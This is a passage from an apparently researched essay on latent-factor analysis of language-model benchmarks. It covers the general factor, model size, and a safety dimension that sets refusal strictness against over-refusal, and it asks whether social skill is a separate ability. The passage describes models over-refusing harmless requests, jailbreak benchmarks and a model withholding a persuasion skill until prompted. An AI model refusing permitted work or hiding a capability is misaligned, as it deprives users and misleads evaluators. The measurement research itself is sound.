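Even then, the ordering assumptions would make a social ability harder to detect. It is reasonable to assume that a chemist knows at least as much chemistry as a skilled generalist, but there is no reason to assume that the chemist is at least as good at calming an angry customer. The assumption about model families similarly tends to raise the estimates for each release above those for the previous one on every axis. If a developer's newer models became better at code and worse with people, this assumption would push their social estimates upwards. An analyst looking for a social axis would have to drop both assumptions for that axis and would need a fuller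 table to compensate.

Adding more axes would not have helped either. A fifth or sixth axis fitted to the same table could only have divided the puzzles, science questions and software tasks more finely, because those are the differences the scores reflect. MIRT can estimate several abilities for each language model, but it can only separate abilities that the tests in the table already separate.

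## How many abilities benchmark scores reveal, and what the general factor reflects

Researchers have variously reported one, three, five and eight abilities behind benchmark scores. They used different tests, models and rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. A count of one could look like evidence that social skill isn't separate from general capability.

### Rules for choosing the number of factors

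Analysts usually start with the eigenvalues of the correlations among the tests. Each eigenvalue measures how much variance lies along one direction in the scores, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. If ten tests correlate with one another at 0.72, the first eigenvalue is 7.48 and the other nine are 0.28 each, so one direction accounts for 75% of the variance.

A second ability can be present even when the first eigenvalue accounts for a large share of the variance. In the battery of 18 technical tests and two social ones, social and general ability correlate at only 0.3, yet the first eigenvalue is 14.9 out of 20, also 75%. The second is 1.65, or 8%. An analyst who looked only at the first share could not tell this battery from one that doesn't measure social ability.

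Some analysts use the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single standardized test. This rule tends to keep too many factors because chance can also produce eigenvalues above 1. If 60 models had random scores on 44 tests, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1. In real data with a few strong factors, less variance is left over, so fewer eigenvalues exceed 1, but chance can still push some of them above it.

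Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for chance. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of models and tests as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the one in the same position in the random tables. With 20 tests, the second eigenvalue of random data averages about 2.4 for 30 models, 1.6 for 156 and 1.2 for 1,000. The social ability in the example has an eigenvalue of 1.65, so it would be missed with 30 models, borderline with 156 and clear with 1,000.

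Fit indices approach the question from the other side. The analyst fits a model with a chosen number of factors and checks how well it reproduces the observed correlations. Two common indices, RMSEA and CFI, both start from χ², a measure of the total mismatch. They compare it with the degrees of freedom, df, which for a single factor is the number of correlations minus the number of loadings. With N language models,

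RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

where χ²₀ and df₀ belong to a baseline in which no two tests correlate. RMSEA is the misfit per degree of freedom, so 0 is perfect. CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the factors remove, so 1 is perfect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual limits. A model is acceptable with an RMSEA of at most 0.10 and a CFI of at least 0.90, and excellent with an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95.

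The RMSEA and CFI can disagree badly. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted one factor to the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, using 3,792 models. Six benchmarks have 15 correlations and six loadings, which leaves 9 degrees of freedom. Before a correction for the uneven distribution of scores, χ² was about 3,160 for the one-factor model and about 31,950 for the baseline, which assumes the benchmarks are uncorrelated. The RMSEA was therefore 0.304, three times its acceptable limit, while the CFI was 0.901, just within its own. The benchmarks correlate so strongly that the baseline fits very poorly. A single factor fits much better but still leaves a good deal unexplained.

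### Evidence for a single factor

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten current benchmarks covering science, mathematics, code, long documents, instruction following and agentic tasks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, slightly more than the dominant factor in the WILD dataset. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond.

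One of the ten benchmarks, the conversational-agent test τ²-bench, has some social content. It loads 0.818 on the general factor, so about a third of the variance in its scores (1 − 0.818² ≈ 0.33) is unrelated to that factor. This third could include skill at dealing with users, but one such test is not enough to separate that skill from noise.

Another result from the same study shows how much the number of factors found depends on the tests used. The researchers adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The models' combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a visual version of Raven's matrices in which the test-taker completes a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is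 weak evidence of a separate visual ability. Even so, the factor analysis of 156 models could not have found such an ability, because none of its ten benchmarks tests visual patterns.

Epoch AI compares how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. It sorts the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so none of the categories is social. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

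The gap is small, but it allows a rough estimate of how closely the underlying abilities are related. If all the benchmarks in a category measure one ability, and all benchmarks are equally noisy, then only noise keeps the within-category correlation of 0.79 below 1, and the abilities behind two different categories correlate at 0.68 / 0.79, or 0.86. That is high, but well below the 0.965 that Paquin and Jain estimated for STEM and non-STEM ability. The estimate is rough because the "other" category is unlikely to measure a single ability and some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common.

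A wide range of release dates also raises these correlations, because newer models do better on almost every test. The models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI warns that scores might correlate less across benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Federiakin argues most strongly for a single factor, and calls it "futile" to fit several abilities to the six leaderboard benchmarks. One reason is the lack of a good theory of which abilities to expect. The other is that the benchmarks load so heavily on the general factor that any additional factors would correlate almost perfectly with one another.

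The lack of a theory is an obstacle, and borrowing one from human psychology hasn't helped much. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to fit abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, to the leaderboard results of 591 models. As Kearns describes, they could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a second factor that mixed reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

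The argument from high loadings is weaker, because not all the loadings are high. The science benchmark ARC loads 0.997 on the single factor, but GSM8K loads 0.740 and TruthfulQA 0.652, which leaves 45% and 57% of their variance unexplained. To improve the poor fit, Federiakin allowed pairs of residuals to correlate. The residuals for MMLU and GSM8K correlated at 0.40, which Federiakin attributes to the mathematics and science questions in MMLU. If the leaderboard had included three or four mathematics benchmarks, an analyst would probably have reported a mathematics factor.

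A single factor fitted the second version of the leaderboard better. Across 1,543 models and six newer benchmarks, correcting the scores for guessing lowered the RMSEA from 0.134, a poor fit, to 0.092, an acceptable one.

### Three factors, eight factors and "Claudiness"

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues carried out the first factor analysis of language models, which is now mainly of historical interest. They used 34 HELM tasks and 29 models, the newest from January 2023, and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. According to Kearns, the RMSEA was 0.26 and the CFI 0.70, both far outside the usual limits for acceptable fit. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few models.

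The three factors may be compatible with a general one. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, as it would if all three partly depended on a general ability.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They chose the number by keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aiming to explain 85% of the variance, and they didn't compare the results with random data. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. When the researchers left out a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared in nearly the same form. This shows that a few unusual models didn't produce the factors. It is weaker evidence that the factors didn't arise by chance, because each smaller sample reused 70% of the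 original models.

Maimon and colleagues treat the eight skills as uncorrelated. Their rotation favours loadings near zero, so it divides any general factor among the skills. Their eight-skill result is therefore closer to the one-factor findings than it appears.

One of the eight factors is named "Social / Ethical Judgment". A language model proposed the names after seeing which tasks loaded most heavily on each factor. The highest loading on the social factor is only 0.38, for CivilComments, a test of recognising toxic online comments, which means the factor accounts for about 14% of the variation in CivilComments scores. The next highest is 0.33, for MMLU. The name would need support from a second social test, but MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge. DailyDialog, a test built from everyday conversations, loads 0.78 on a different factor, the one for general language understanding.

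The data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index contain a weak second dimension. Epoch AI's essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models with at least eight scores, on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight on it. Under parallel analysis, the second component is borderline and the rest look like noise.

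The second component has positive weights on computer use and other agentic tasks, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Its five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude and its five lowest are all from OpenAI, so the essay calls it "Claudiness". The essay argues that this pattern matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

The analysis may understate differences between models because many scores were missing, and the essay replaces each one with a weighted average from the five most similar models. If a model had an unusual talent that would show only on benchmarks it hadn't taken, the filled-in scores would hide it.

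None of these studies set out to measure social skill, though most include something that comes near it:

| Study | Result | Closest thing to a social test |
|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | One factor | τ²-bench, for conversational agents |
| Federiakin | One factor, with correlated residuals | None on the first leaderboard; questions about sarcasm and murder mysteries on the second |
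| Ilić and Gignac | A general factor and a mixed one | None; mostly MMLU subjects |
| Burnell and colleagues | Three factors | BBQ, on social stereotypes, which loaded on reasoning |
| Maimon and colleagues | Eight factors | CivilComments, BBQ and DailyDialog |
| Epoch AI | One component and a borderline second | The Agent Company, with its simulated colleagues |

Even the tests in the last column have little in common, since recognising a toxic comment is quite different from calming an angry customer. None of the studies had two or more tests of the same social skill. Extra factors can appear when a battery contains several tests of an unusual kind. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe their eight safety benchmarks.

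### How much of the general factor is model size

The general factor summarises what makes some models better than others at nearly everything. Size is an obvious candidate, since developers have found that larger models trained on more data do better on most tasks. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model, so psychologists never had to allow for one. Kearns argues that, in language models, the general factor is largely a proxy for parameter count.

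Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes logic, counting and sarcasm. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. In a conventional linear factor analysis, one of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. The logarithm of parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor.

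Kearns built a "structured capabilities model" to separate size from ability. The logarithm of a language model's parameter count partly determines each of its abilities, and the abilities determine its scores through a logistic curve that allows for guessing. Models of the same size can still differ in ability. In this analysis no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the earlier dominant factor was illusory.

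But this version adds both size and the logistic curve. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore broke up the dominant factor. It stretches differences between scores near the top of the range or near the guessing level, which changes how strongly the subtasks correlate. Adding size to the logistic version made the fit slightly worse, raising the RMSEA from 0.062 to 0.068, although a criterion that weighs likelihood against the number of parameters favoured including size.

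A simpler check in the same study supports the same conclusion. The average rank correlation between scores on two subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. If size were the only thing the subtasks had in common, the correlation would have fallen to about zero.

The drop is about as large as expected if model size is one of several influences on scores. If size explains 30% of the variance in each of two tests that correlate at 0.64, controlling for it leaves a correlation of (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.49. Kearns found that size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask.

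Model size also predicts new results much less accurately than other test scores do. Kearns held out one subtask at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the rest. Predictions based on abilities estimated from the other 18 subtasks had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on size alone. Models of the same size evidently differ in ways that affect many subtasks.

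Parameter count accounts for part of the variation in the main factor in three studies: 25% for Ilić and Gignac's general factor, 47% for Kearns's and 49% for Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor. Some of the rest probably reflects the amount and quality of training data and better training methods, which also raise many scores at once. Kearns is right that size is a large part of the general factor, but the evidence doesn't support equating the two.

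Hardy and colleagues reached a similar view by estimating how each ability in their bifactor model changes with model size, controlling for who submitted a model and how it was trained. The general factor rose steeply and consistently with size. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed, apart from the one for MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge. This suggests that larger models do better on most benchmarks mainly because their general ability is higher.

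The subtask closest to social skill in Kearns's data is recognising sarcasm in multiple-choice questions. This is very different from handling a conversation, so it gives only a small hint about whether social skill would behave differently from other abilities. In the structured model, the sarcasm questions load strongly on the second factor, together with questions about humorous changes to names and common-sense judgements about causes. This factor, the most nearly social of the three main ones, was also the most closely related to model size, which predicted 55% of its variation.

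### Why the choice of models changes the correlation

Anything that raises all abilities together makes them correlate, and how strongly depends on how much the chosen models differ in it. Let scale stand for size, training compute and other such influences. Suppose that a model's technical ability is scale plus an independent part with a variance of 1, and its social ability is scale plus another independent part, also with a variance of 1. If scale has variance V among the models in the study, the correlation between the two abilities is

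r = V / (V + 1)

In a group that ranges from small, old models to the newest large ones, V might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. In a group of models of similar scale, V might be 0.25, which gives a correlation of 0.2. The independent parts are the same size in both groups. A researcher studying the first group would report a strong general factor, and one studying the second would report two largely separate abilities, even though the same process produced the models in both.

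Most of the studies above resemble the first group. Burnell and colleagues' models ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, and Kearns's from under 1 billion to over 140 billion. Their strong general factors are useful for comparing models across such a range. They are much less useful for judging whether two leading models with the same general score could differ in social skill, which is the comparison the definition of a social dimension requires.

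Choosing models of equal size wouldn't fully solve the problem, since models with the same parameter count can differ greatly in general capability. It is better to compare models with similar general scores, or to estimate general ability from many non-social tests and examine the variation in social scores that it doesn't explain. But narrowing the range of models leaves fewer of them, with smaller differences between them, so noise makes up more of the variation in scores.

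The factors may change as models do. Maimon and colleagues estimated their skills from 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones. The error was about 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Maimon and colleagues conclude that the skill space remains largely stable, with a few models departing from it. But an error three or four times as large is also a reason to be cautious about applying a factor count from one generation to the next.

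### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Even if scale explains much of the general factor, we still don't know why scale improves so many abilities at once. Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes different work to improve. The abilities still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of them.

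The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. Early large language models learned to predict the next word in mostly unfiltered web text and then outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks, which looks more like a deep world.

Benchmark scores can't easily distinguish a contingent world from a deep one. The example with V = 4 describes a contingent world if scale represents a developer's budget, which pays for separate work on technical and social ability. In a deep world, both tests might measure one ability with a variance of 4, each with its own noise of variance 1. The correlation would again be 0.8, so one test of each kind can't separate the two worlds. With several tests of each kind, a contingent world could leave correlated residuals among the social tests, but only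 if developers differed in the share of their budgets they spent on social skill. If they all divided their budgets in the same proportions, the scores would show a single factor even though every ability was separate.

The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic worked hard on agentic coding, but the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which would be hard to explain if improving one ability improved all of them equally. The essay treats developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries as stronger evidence, though training on these data might also generalise well to other tasks.

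The leaderboard data contain a similar trade-off. Hardy and colleagues found that models with a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, scored much higher on the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. These models scored lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Federiakin also found a negative residual correlation between the two benchmarks. Both studies compare existing models, so other differences between the models could explain the trade-off, but a single underlying ability would not by itself produce it.

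The essay suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make weak generalisation look more common than it is.

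A new test of social skill could serve this purpose if developers had not already trained for it. In a deep world, improving a model's reasoning would also make it better with people. In a contingent world, the link between social skill and general capability would depend on what developers chose to fund, and a single company could break it by training mainly for social skill.

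## Safety behaviour as a dimension separate from reasoning

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, some much more strictly than others. A model's strictness needn't depend on how well it reasons. If latent-variable methods can find any dimension besides general capability, safety benchmarks are a likely place to find it, since most of them test what a model refuses.

### Two dimensions from unlabelled answers

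The clearest result comes from *BenchMIRT* (2026), in which the non-profit research institute Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the results of 100 open-weight language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the safety suite for Ai2's Olmo 3 models. The fitting procedure used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it still produced two dominant dimensions, reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

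Some of the correlations between benchmark scores and the two estimated abilities are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Refusing disguised harmful requests | 0.14 | −0.90 |
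| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The safety benchmarks correlate negatively with the safety dimension because less safe models happen to score higher on it. The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary, so a correlation of −0.90 is as strong as one of 0.90.

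Ai2 estimated the abilities from the same answers that make up the benchmark scores, so some high correlations were inevitable. The grouping of the benchmarks is more informative because it emerged without labels. Six safety benchmarks had correlations of at least 0.84 in absolute value with the safety dimension, and none of the six correlated with reasoning above 0.40.

The fitted model also predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumed each language model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. A one-ability model would also capture the differences in difficulty that the simpler method ignores, so this gain is not evidence for a second ability.

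Ai2 points out that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the result may not apply to current models.

### Why a test of social bias followed reasoning

BBQ is about the assumptions people make about each other, yet it correlates at 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. In one example from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons poorly.

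Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found the same pattern. Model rankings on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Burnell and colleagues' factor analysis had also grouped BBQ with reasoning, so the pattern now appears in three separate datasets.

The dimension an item measures depends on why some models pass it and others fail, so social content alone does not produce a social dimension. For example, a question about two people at the gym measures reading if models fail it because they read carelessly.

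Ai2's data included only one bias benchmark, BBQ, which could hardly have formed its own dimension, so the BBQ result doesn't rule out a separate tendency to stereotype. But Desai and colleagues compared several bias benchmarks and found that their rankings of models often agreed weakly or not at all. Rankings were more similar between different groups within one benchmark, such as gender and race in BBQ, than between different benchmarks for the same group. The design of a test apparently affected the rankings more than the bias it was meant to measure.

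WMDP correlates with reasoning slightly more strongly than BBQ does, but in the opposite direction. It tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm, and Ai2 counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result. If each question has four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time and get a safety score of 75%, while a model that knows 80% of the answers and gives them will get 20%. The guessing model is less dangerous in one sense, but only because it knows less. A test that counted failure to persuade someone as safe behaviour could correlate negatively with capability for the same reason.

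### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions within safety itself, using results from 134 language models on eight benchmarks. They first fitted a separate one-ability model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations among those estimates.

Fitting one benchmark at a time keeps the number of parameters manageable. Small samples can still produce implausibly high discrimination estimates, so the researchers also penalised extreme values of discrimination and difficulty.

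One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a good fit by the CFI (0.97). The researchers named the three from the benchmarks that load on them:

- Refusal strictness has three tests of refusing harmful requests at one end (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB). At the other is OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
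- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusing harmful requests.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

The first factor is the most convincing. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse more of the harmful requests tend to answer fewer of the harmless ones. If general capability were the main influence on all these scores, the correlations would be positive, because better models would do well on both kinds of test. Desai and colleagues also found a strong negative relationship between the two kinds of test.

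The other two factors rest on only two benchmarks each. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so the "contextual harm" factor could partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their factor names need more validation.

The two-stage method assumes that no item draws on more than one ability. To check this, the researchers also fitted multidimensional models directly to 5,055 items and used them to predict the answers of held-out language models. Adding a second ability raised the probability assigned to each actual answer by about 2.2% on average, a third by a further 1.0%, and a fourth by only 0.3%. For comparison, separating STEM from non-STEM ability in MMLU improved predictions by about 0.03%, though on a somewhat different test. The evidence for at least two safety dimensions is therefore strong,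 but the evidence for a third depends on the statistical criterion used.

None of the eight benchmarks is a standard reasoning test, so this study can't directly show how refusal strictness relates to general capability. BenchMIRT shows this relationship for older models.

A single safety benchmark can mix several behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 language models' answers to HarmBench, which contains direct requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted text. Their best statistical model with one ability gave held-out answers an average probability of 72%, compared with 77% for one with a separate ability for each type of request. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing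 a song depends mostly on whether the language model memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating the remaining two types raised the average probability by only about one percentage point.

### Shortened safety tests

Once researchers know which dimensions a set of benchmarks measures, they can build a short test for each. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose 25 items per dimension, 75 in all, from more than 5,000. On held-out models, the tests had lower errors than randomly chosen items did: 24% lower for refusal strictness, 15% lower for truthfulness, and only 3% lower for contextual harm.

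Their results also show that a short general test can measure a less common ability less accurately than a short test of that ability alone. The ranking from the 25-item truthfulness test correlated at 0.73 with the full TruthfulQA ranking. When the researchers spread 25 items across all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60.

Averaging negatively correlated tests causes a different problem, because their scores partly cancel out. Model rankings from a random 25-item sample had a correlation of 0.65 with those from the eight-benchmark average. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82, because they no longer cancelled the refusal scores. A social index could have the same weakness if it averaged, for example, success at persuasion with reluctance to manipulate.

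*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) chose items adaptively from six safety benchmarks, using a single ability for each benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones.

Adaptive item selection worked poorly on SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. The rank correlation was only 0.82 with 3,000 adaptively chosen items, but 0.97 with 3,000 random items. Scoring the random items by IRT also gave 0.97, so the problem was the choice of items. The procedure may have favoured items that measure the most common ability and neglected other categories. Spagliardi and colleagues also had only 19 models to calibrate more than 11,000 items, so many of the high discriminations may have been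 due to chance. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

### What made the second dimension visible

Ai2's data contained thousands of questions about refusing harmful requests, from several benchmarks. If it had contained only one small jailbreak test among 15 reasoning benchmarks, the safety dimension would probably have looked like noise. The capability indices contain no comparable group of social tests.

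The models' results on those questions also had to differ. Stewart and colleagues began with four sets of harmful requests, but the average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. Social tests that every current model passes would be equally uninformative, however well designed.

Finally, training, and not only general capability, can cause differences in safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and one of the three safest has only 20 billion. It also finds that later training, including training on another model's outputs, can make a model less safe. However, it attributes part of the safest models' advantage to their reasoning, so safety and capability aren't wholly independent.

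Safety behaviour and reasoning may overlap much more outside refusal tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a single factor behind 37 behaviours, such as avoiding strategic deception, in 24 models. The factor accounts for 60% of the variance and correlates at 0.72 with capability. That correlation comes from only 19 models, so the true value could be between about 0.4 and 0.9, and with 24 models only a large second factor could have been distinguished from chance. Still, behaving well in a complicated situation may require understanding it, which would make these scores correlate more strongly with capability than scores on simple refusal tests do.

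A shared scoring method could also create a false dimension. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted how similarly they ranked models better than whether they tested the same subject. This could account for part of the safety dimension, but probably not for the opposition between refusal and over-refusal. Language models judged both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, and a judge biased towards certain models would have raised their scores on both.

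### An ability or a trained disposition

Stewart and colleagues describe refusal as a disposition, or tendency, that training produces. Most models at the low end of the second dimension probably could refuse if their developers had trained them to, but calling the dimension "safety ability" suggests that they can't.

More ability never makes success less likely, but a disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore replace the usual S-shaped curve with a hill:

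P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the model is likely to succeed, and A scales the peak to 1. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both fail.

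Refusal works in a similar way. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability σ(2(θ + 1)) and answers a harmless one with probability σ(2(1 − θ)), where θ is its strictness:

| Strictness | Refuses the harmful request | Answers the harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The careless model and the overcautious one get the same average, though they fail in opposite ways.

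The scores also reflect a real ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This skill would raise both scores, while strictness raises one and lowers the other. If skill and strictness are unrelated and each affects both scores equally strongly, the scores correlate at (S − T) / (S + T), where S is the variance in skill and T the variance in strictness. A correlation of −0.7, roughly what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found, implies that T is nearly six times S, or more if the scores are noisy. On this rough calculation, models differ far more in strictness than in skill.

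The same ambiguity would affect a social dimension. Suppose two models have equal general capability, but one calms 70% of angry customers and the other calms 40%. The first may understand people better, or its developer may have trained it to be patient and apologetic. The response matrix would look the same either way. Both explanations fit the definition of a social dimension, but only better understanding would be evidence of a separate social skill. Similarly, a low score on a persuasion test may mean that the model declined to try.

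Changing the instructions would help to distinguish disposition from ability. If the weaker model also calmed 70% of customers when told to be patient, the original gap was mostly due to disposition. If it stayed at 40%, a difference in ability would be more likely, although the instruction might also have been poor. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts in this way to shift six families of models towards or away from risk-taking, sociability and answering without enough knowledge. Their estimates of these dispositions from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining dispositions with capabilities predicted success better than either did alone.

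In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since released test items for 28 dispositions, including agreeableness, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism. A language model wrote the items, each with an intended range of disposition levels for which the keyed answer is correct. Without seeing those ranges, a second language model identified them exactly for 30.5% of the items and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the items to estimate any AI system's dispositions, so it remains unknown whether language models differ in these dispositions independently of capability.

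The distinction between ability and disposition matters when assessing risk. A model that can't persuade people will probably need further training before it can, but a model that has the skill and is disposed not to use it might start using it after a change of prompt.

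## Whether tests of social understanding and interaction rank models differently

Several research groups have tested language models on social tasks, such as advising someone about a difficult relationship, finding the liar in a game, or comforting a person in distress. If social ability is a separate dimension, these tests should rank models differently from tests of knowledge and reasoning. But a different ranking can also come from a noisy test, a doubtful answer key, or differences in how models interpret the task's goal.

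### An early claim that social intelligence is distinct

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, built a test called SESI from popular posts in a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Each question describes a situation and offers four answers, and the correct answer condenses the five most popular replies to the post. The test has 100 questions for each of five abilities, including empathy and influencing others. They gave it to 13 models, counted exact matches with the answer key, and compared the scores with nine academic benchmarks. SESI scores correlated less with the academic benchmarks than those benchmarks did with one another, so Xu and colleagues concluded that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence in language models.

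The individual correlations support this less well. SESI correlated at 0.53 with MMLU but at 0.75 with Natural Questions, another test of factual knowledge. MMLU itself correlated at only 0.51 with Natural Questions, so by the same reasoning it would measure something distinct from knowledge. With 13 models, an observed correlation of 0.53 is also compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.84.

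The oldest model, davinci, had a large effect on the correlation between SESI and MMLU. It scored 0.4% on SESI, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, so it probably failed to answer in the expected format. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.65.

The limited number of questions explains little of what remains. On a 500-question test, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, while the other models' scores have a standard deviation of almost 8 points. Noise of that size would lower a correlation by only about 4%.

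A bigger concern is that GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models tested, helped write the questions. It summarised the posts, condensed the replies into correct answers, and wrote some of the wrong answers. It got the highest score, 55.2%, slightly ahead of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 beat it on all nine academic benchmarks. Experts checked the finished questions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo may still have had an advantage on answers it worded itself.

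SESI scores also depend on how agreeable a model is. Models most often erred by being friendly regardless of the situation, such as by recommending tolerance however badly someone had behaved. Xu and colleagues told six models to be agreeable or disagreeable, and all six scored 3 to 6 points higher when told to be disagreeable.

### Games with a winner

Games don't need an answer key, because the rules decide who wins. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, had ten models play 22 games, ranging from bargaining to games in which players must find hidden opponents by talking to one another. They converted the results of the 18 competitive games into Elo-style ratings R, using the formula

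P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo rating system is the Rasch model on a different scale, with the opponent's rating in place of an item's difficulty. A 400-point lead over an opponent means 10 to 1 odds of winning.

Models' ratings in the hidden-opponent games closely followed their general capability, with rank correlations of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro and 0.76 with GPQA. The correlations were higher with two tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. They were 0.90 with ToMBench and 0.87 with FANToM.

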